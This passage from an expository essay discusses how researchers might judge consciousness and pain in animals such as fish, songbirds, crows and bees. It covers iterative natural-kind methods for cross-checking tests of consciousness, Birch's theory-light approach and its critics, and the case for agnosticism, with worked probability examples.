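Sasaki (佐々木, 2025), in *非ヒト動物の痛みをめぐって* (On the Pain of Non-Human Animals), argues that the dispute creates difficulties for both sides. Defenders of fish pain usually want to deny that some other creatures feel pain. A headless frog wipes acid off its back and a nematode learns to avoid harm, but few people think that either feels pain. Suppose a defender says that feeling pain requires a brain but not a neocortex. Studies of healthy people cannot support this, because they all have a neocortex. Studies of animals could support it only if we already knew which animals feel pain. Sasaki concludes that even if multiple realisation answers Key, we still cannot know whether fish feel pain.

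This conclusion assumes that we must know what pain requires before we can attribute it to a fish. For the argument from mechanisms, it is enough to find a mechanism in the fish's brain that is sufficient for pain there. But showing that a human mechanism is sufficient in a fish means extending the human evidence to a very different brain, which raises much of the same difficulty.

Sasaki then raises the same problem for those who deny fish pain. Their evidence also comes from human reports, and a rat's cortex differs from a human's. Carruthers takes the strict view that the evidence connects experience only with brains that share information as human brains do, among human systems such as the one for speech. No other animal meets this condition. He accepts that we cannot know whether human infants are conscious either, and thinks there may be no fact of the matter about animals. The philosopher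 Dylan Black objects that human brains also differ from one another, so a strict enough reading would cast doubt on whether other people are conscious.

Key lets all mammals and birds qualify, so his argument does not imply that dogs or rats feel nothing. But the human evidence fits several requirements equally well, including a human cortex, any mammal's cortex, and any brain with the right kind of loops. To choose the second or third, Key has to go beyond what people report, just as defenders of fish pain do when they choose an even broader requirement. Michel recommends suspending judgement about animals without a neocortex. Sasaki replies that, to be consistent, Michel should also suspend judgement about animals that have one.

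We can be more confident that rats feel pain than that fish do without drawing a line between animals that feel pain and animals that don't. Rats share more of our brain organisation and a more recent ancestor with us, so on Sober's reasoning the human case is stronger evidence about rats than about fish. The lack of a neocortex then makes pain less probable in fish, by an amount that depends on how likely pain is without one, and we can accept this without denying that mammals feel pain.

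## How strong can the conclusion become?

Someone can be more confident that rats feel pain than that fish do, without having enough evidence to accept either conclusion. This is the difference between a weak abduction, which makes a hypothesis worth testing, and a strong one, which justifies accepting it.

Research on the disease pellagra illustrates the difference. A doctor who noticed only that badly fed people often had pellagra would have had a reason to investigate their diet, but germs might also have spread easily where those people lived. Joseph Goldberger tried to infect well-fed people with pellagra. As Mckilliam recounts, he failed, and the hypothesis that a poor diet causes pellagra explained his failure better than the germ hypothesis did.

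According to Negro and Mudrik, current arguments that beings unable to report are conscious are weak because researchers lack a well-established theory of consciousness to support them and have already used their best evidence to form that hypothesis. For example, songbirds resemble people in noticing a changed pattern of sounds. This suggests that the birds hear consciously, but citing the same resemblance again does not test whether they do.

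Evidence can sometimes support the hypothesis it was used to form. Adams and Leverrier proposed a new planet to explain known deviations in Uranus's orbit, and those deviations were still good evidence for the planet. But their hypothesis also allowed them to calculate where the planet should be, which astronomers could check with a telescope. The hypothesis that songbirds hear consciously also implies further behaviour and brain activity, but a songbird with the same mechanism and no experience might show all of it too.

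A weak abduction can still yield a high probability. The songbird calculation gave a probability of 0.84 after two tests, but it relied on an assumed 0.9 chance that a songbird with a workspace hears consciously. Researchers would have to justify that assumption to make the abduction strong.

### Checking tests against one another

Researchers can measure how often a test for consciousness is wrong only if they have another way of knowing who is conscious, in which case they would not need the test. *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond* (Bayne, Seth and colleagues, 2024) considers three ways around this problem.

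Researchers can argue that a new test is a version of one that people already trust. Doctors accept that a patient who moves when asked is conscious, so they might accept the same of a patient who imagines playing tennis when asked. But this argument does not justify using the test on a different population. Researchers can also derive a test from a theory of consciousness, but scientists take at least 22 theories seriously, and checking what a theory implies about disputed cases itself requires a test.

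Bayne and colleagues prefer the iterative natural kind method, which Nicholas Shea and Tim Bayne described in 2010 and Mckilliam also defends. It assumes that consciousness is a natural kind, so its signs should occur together for a common reason. As in the procedure that Dung describes, researchers start with healthy adults, keep the signs that agree with one another, and then apply them to other populations. Findings in a new population can also change their view of an earlier one, much as people first judged temperature by touch and now use thermometers to correct those judgments.

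Two rounds of the method might use the following tests, all of which exist.

| Test | What researchers look for |
|---|---|
| Command | Brain activity like that of healthy people when they ask the person to imagine playing tennis |
| Story | Brain activity like that of healthy people who are following a film |
| Sound | A brain response when the overall pattern in a series of tones changes |
| Pulse | Complex brain activity after a magnetic pulse |
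| Sniff | A change in sniffing when the person smells something pleasant or unpleasant |

In the first round, researchers give the command, story, sound and pulse tests to adults who can report, both awake and under general anaesthesia. Suppose these adults nearly always pass when awake and fail under anaesthesia. The tests then agree with one another and with the reports, so researchers provisionally trust all four.

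In the second round, they add the sniff test and examine 100 patients who do not respond at the bedside after a severe brain injury. Suppose any two of the command, story, pulse and sniff tests give the same result for 80 patients, but the sound test gives the same result as each of the others for only 55. If half the patients pass each test, two unrelated tests would agree on about 50 patients by chance, so the sound test agrees with the others only slightly more often than chance would predict.

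Researchers now trust the sound test less in patients and have a reason to test healthy adults again. The test may detect whether someone is paying attention to the sounds, which the awake volunteers had been asked to do. Researchers could play the sounds to awake people absorbed in a film. If these people failed, the test would miss some people who are plainly conscious. Researchers would then take their revised list to infants or monkeys.

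Individual patients may also pass one test and fail another. Suppose researchers estimate that 90% of conscious patients and 5% of unconscious ones pass the command test, and that the figures for the story test are 85% and 15%. A patient who seemed equally likely to be conscious or unconscious passes the command test and fails the story test. If the two results are independent among conscious patients and among unconscious ones, the probability of this combination is 0.9 × 0.15, or 0.135, if she is conscious, and 0.05 × 0.85, or about 0.043, if she is not. The probability that she is conscious is therefore about 0.76, so her story test result is probably a false negative.

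These error rates apply only to the population they came from. An AI system might follow commands very well, but this would be much weaker evidence of consciousness than it is in a patient.

The pulse test has some independent support. Negro and Mudrik report that it is very good at predicting which patients will recover consciousness. Integrated information theory inspired the test, but people who reject the theory can still rely on this record. Recovery is an imperfect check on the test, because a patient who later recovers may have been unconscious when tested. Crows don't allow even this check, because they never become able to report.

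### What agreement between tests shows

Tests that detect consciousness should agree, and tests of different kinds are less likely to share errors. But tests might also agree because they all detect something else, such as whether information is available for reasoning and action. Further rounds would then produce a better test for this access to information. If Phillips is right that people fail to report faint experiences, this problem could arise from the start, because researchers would have classified some conscious states as unconscious.

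Negro and Mudrik also worry that the first list of signs is always based on people. Researchers can revise the list as they go, but they might still miss forms of consciousness that have little in common with ours.

Davoody Beni (2026) argues in *The flawed logic of theory-free natural kind reasoning* that Mckilliam's version of the method cannot stay neutral between theories, as it is supposed to, because it uses inference to the best explanation, which relies on ideas that researchers already hold. That seems right, since someone has to judge which explanation of the tests' agreement is best. But it is a serious problem only for those who claim to use no theory at all, and Bayne and colleagues accept that any way of checking tests may need some theory.

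Mckilliam acknowledges in *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* that repeatedly refining measurements faces serious challenges in this field. Negro and Mudrik doubt that the method can ever produce strong abductions rather than less weak ones. The method can show that a test is bad, as with the sound test, but it has no comparable way to show that the remaining tests detect experience.

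### When the population changes

The method also requires researchers to decide which population comes next. By ancestry, a newborn is closer to healthy adults than an adult octopus is, but some measures of cognitive ability might reverse the order. Bayne and colleagues suggested starting with difficult human cases and then moving to animals and AI. In an exchange with critics about where animals belong in this order, Bayne et al. (2024) pointed out that they had put our close animal relatives in the same neighbouring group as infants and unresponsive patients.

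Megan Peters, in her 2026 preprint *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts*, thinks that before asking whether a crow or a machine is conscious, researchers should ask whether any properties cluster together across such different beings. If the properties that cluster in people don't cluster in other populations, we may learn nothing about those populations from a test based on that cluster.

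Peters proposes a Bayesian model with a latent variable, a hidden quantity that researchers infer from how observable things vary together, as a teacher infers a pupil's ability from marks in several subjects. In her model, a result in one population changes researchers' confidence about another more when they judge the two to be similar in several respects. For example, if the pulse and sound tests agreed in macaques, a researcher might become much more confident in using them on chimpanzees but barely more confident in using them on crows.

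The model makes such judgements explicit, so two researchers who reach different conclusions about crows can see whether they disagree about the data or about how close crows are to people. But it does not establish which kinds of closeness matter for experience, so someone who thinks ancestry matters most and someone who thinks organisation does could both use the model correctly and still disagree. Peters presents it as a roadmap for finding out what can be discovered, and does not claim that it will give definite answers.

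### Can researchers avoid choosing a theory?

Birch hopes to make progress without first settling on a theory of consciousness. He rejects "theory-heavy" approaches, which apply a complete theory of human consciousness to animals, because they face the dilemma of demandingness. He also rejects "theory-neutral" approaches, which assume that similar behaviour has similar causes unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Without some theory, researchers cannot say what would count as such a reason.

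Birch's "theory-light" alternative relies on one assumption, the facilitation hypothesis, which is that perceiving a stimulus consciously, rather than unconsciously, helps a being do a cluster of things with it. Birch compares these abilities to the symptoms of a disease. The more of them an animal has, the stronger the evidence that it is conscious, though none of them proves it. He thinks all the currently popular theories of consciousness are compatible with the hypothesis.

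Gottlieb (2024), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the Theory-Light Approach to Non-human Consciousness*, replies that theories might agree on the hypothesis but disagree about which abilities belong in the cluster. He illustrates this with an invented ability, "schlearning." If only one theory implied that consciousness helps with schlearning, researchers who used it as a marker would be relying on that theory, even if they didn't mention it.

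Gottlieb thinks trace conditioning has the same problem. The learning seems to require attention. In one experiment, people who had to predict the puff of air that followed a tone learned the link, but people who had to predict their own blinks did not, presumably because they were attending to something else. But attention may not be enough for experience, since there is evidence that people with blindsight can attend to the part of the visual field where they report seeing nothing.

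Supporters of the marker therefore need another connection between trace conditioning and experience. The main candidate is that trace conditioning requires the animal to make information about the tone widely available in its brain, which will persuade workspace theorists but not everyone else. Gottlieb concludes that trace conditioning is clear evidence of consciousness on only a handful of theories. He thinks the same of related forms of learning, including rapid reversal learning.

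A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a researcher gives a combined probability of 0.3 to theories on which only conscious bees could learn across a gap, and thinks that on every other theory conscious and unconscious bees are equally likely to learn. If she starts with a probability of 0.5 that bees are conscious, finding that they can learn across a gap raises it to only about 0.59. If she were certain that one of the theories in the first group was true, it would rise to 1.

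Birch could add abilities that other theories treat as markers of experience, until nearly every theory is represented on the list. But then the weight of each ability would depend on how confident researchers are in the theory behind it, and the approach would no longer be theory-light. The approach is still a sensible way to choose experiments, because researchers can find out which abilities masking removes before they agree on why. But treating the results as evidence of experience requires more theory than the facilitation hypothesis provides.

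### The case for agnosticism

Some scientists think we should remain agnostic about animal experience. One of them is LeDoux, who helped work out how rats learn to react to signals of danger. These reactions depend on the amygdala, a brain region popularly thought of as the "fear centre". LeDoux bases his caution on evidence from people. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) describes experiments in which people saw threatening images too briefly to notice them. Their amygdalas became active and their bodies reacted, but they reported no fear. In later studies with emotional images, healthy participants reported no feelings even when pressed. Some patients with damage to the amygdala can still have emotional experiences.

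In people, the amygdala can respond to a threat without any reported fear, and emotion can occur without a normal amygdala. LeDoux thinks that the feeling of fear comes from cognitive circuits in the cortex. He calls the older threat-response circuits "defensive survival circuits" because the word "fear" encourages people to assume that a freezing animal feels afraid. For example, he thinks researchers invited journalists to credit flies with feelings by comparing the circuits that control freezing in flies to fear circuits in mammals. He also quotes the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who wrote that attributing hunger or fear to another species is "merely a guess about the possible nature of the animal's subjective state".

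The animal welfare biologist Marian Stamp Dawkins has a more general reason for caution. Nobody can explain how brain activity gives rise to experience, even in humans. This explanatory gap makes it hard to say which features of an animal's brain to look for.

Gutfreund objects to the crow and monkey experiments because he thinks unconscious decisions, attention and working memory would explain the results equally well. If a crow with a given mechanism is just as likely to pass a test whether or not the mechanism produces experience, then passing one such test, or twenty, does not change the odds that the mechanism produces experience.

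One reply is that scientists routinely draw conclusions about things they have not observed, and Mckilliam treats the question of other minds as a special case of this practice. Neurologists, for example, infer where a patient's brain is damaged from what she cannot do. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that we can know nothing about animal experience simply because we cannot observe it. But it does not answer Gutfreund. Neurologists can make their inference because damage in a different place would have produced different symptoms, whereas a crow might behave in exactly the same way whether or not experience accompanies its decisions.

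Mckilliam's account of projection provides a better reply. In his example, someone who bites into a red chilli and finds it hot can reasonably conclude that a second red chilli is hot too, even though its redness fits "it is hot" and "it is mild" equally well. Two hypotheses can therefore fit the observations equally well without being equally probable. Anyone who rejects this cannot conclude that other people are conscious either.

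This reply answers the general objection, but its support for a conclusion about a particular animal depends on how much of the human mechanism that animal shares. The support is very strong for other people and fairly strong for monkeys. It is much weaker for bees, because their brains are so different from ours and nobody knows which differences matter. It is therefore reasonable to be agnostic about bees, but harder to defend being agnostic about all nonhuman animals. LeDoux's evidence still matters because it shows that defensive reactions are a poor basis for inferring fear, even in other people.

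### Everyday and scientific standards

Birch explores the remaining disagreement in a dialogue with his inner critic, published on a London School of Economics blog. He begins by arguing that we attribute experience to a dog chasing a ball and to other people for the same reason. Doing so explains their behaviour without supposing a "weird gulf" between them and us.

The critic replies that science has higher standards than everyday life. Someone who sees oddly shaped footprints in the snow can infer that a person wearing such shoes walked past, but a physicist can't propose a new particle just to explain one strange track in a detector. The critic appeals to a rule from the nineteenth-century scientist John Herschel that an explanation should cite only causes we independently know exist and can produce the effect. Darwin took this rule seriously and studied selective breeding to show that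 unconscious forms of selection exist and can produce large changes.

The critic thinks conscious experience fails Herschel's test. Philosophers known as illusionists doubt that experience as we usually conceive of it exists, and others follow Huxley in thinking that it has no effects. Birch answers from his own case. He enjoyed a visit to the Musée d'Orsay in Paris and went back the next year. He is sure that the enjoyment brought him back, rather than some unconscious process that happened at the same time.

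The critic objects that psychology made progress by rejecting this kind of evidence. The philosopher Daniel Dennett wanted scientists to treat what people say about their experiences as something to explain, without assuming that it is accurate. Once scientists had found the mechanisms behind these reports, they could ask whether animals have similar mechanisms without having to ask whether the animals are conscious.

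Birch's example is better evidence that his enjoyment exists than that it caused his second visit. He cannot tell by introspection whether he would have made that visit if the same brain activity had occurred without any enjoyment. If the enjoyment is itself brain activity, there is no such alternative to consider, but he cannot tell by introspection whether it is.

The argument from mechanisms can meet most of the critic's demands. Researchers can establish independently that people have a workspace and that it makes certain abilities possible, so they can use a workspace to explain what songbirds do without breaking Herschel's rule. They need first-person evidence only for the sufficiency claim, which connects the workspace to experience. A strict scientist could therefore accept on scientific grounds that songbirds have a workspace, but accept only by everyday standards that they hear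 consciously. Birch allows for this kind of sceptic, who believes, like everyone else, that pets are conscious but doesn't consider that belief scientific.

Birch finally appeals to William James's point that believing something false is one kind of mistake and failing to believe something true and important is another. Scientists have traditionally guarded much more against the first. Birch thinks that if many animals are conscious, we could miss too much by refusing to consider first-person evidence even as a starting point. His critic considers allowing such evidence a risky bet and would rather keep the current rules.

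People can have good reason to act on a conclusion they are not justified in accepting if a mistake would be bad enough. A cook who thinks there is a one in five chance that a crab feels pain when boiled has good reason to stun it first, if stunning is quick and cheap. Negro and Mudrik likewise think that weak abductions can be enough to guide policy when waiting for better evidence might allow serious harm. Bayne and colleagues note that some people would accept a test that wrongly counts many beings as conscious if it rarely misses one that is. Such choices depend on how bad each kind of mistake would be, which is not evidence about what the crab feels, so the chance that it would feel pain is still one in five after the cook decides to stun it.
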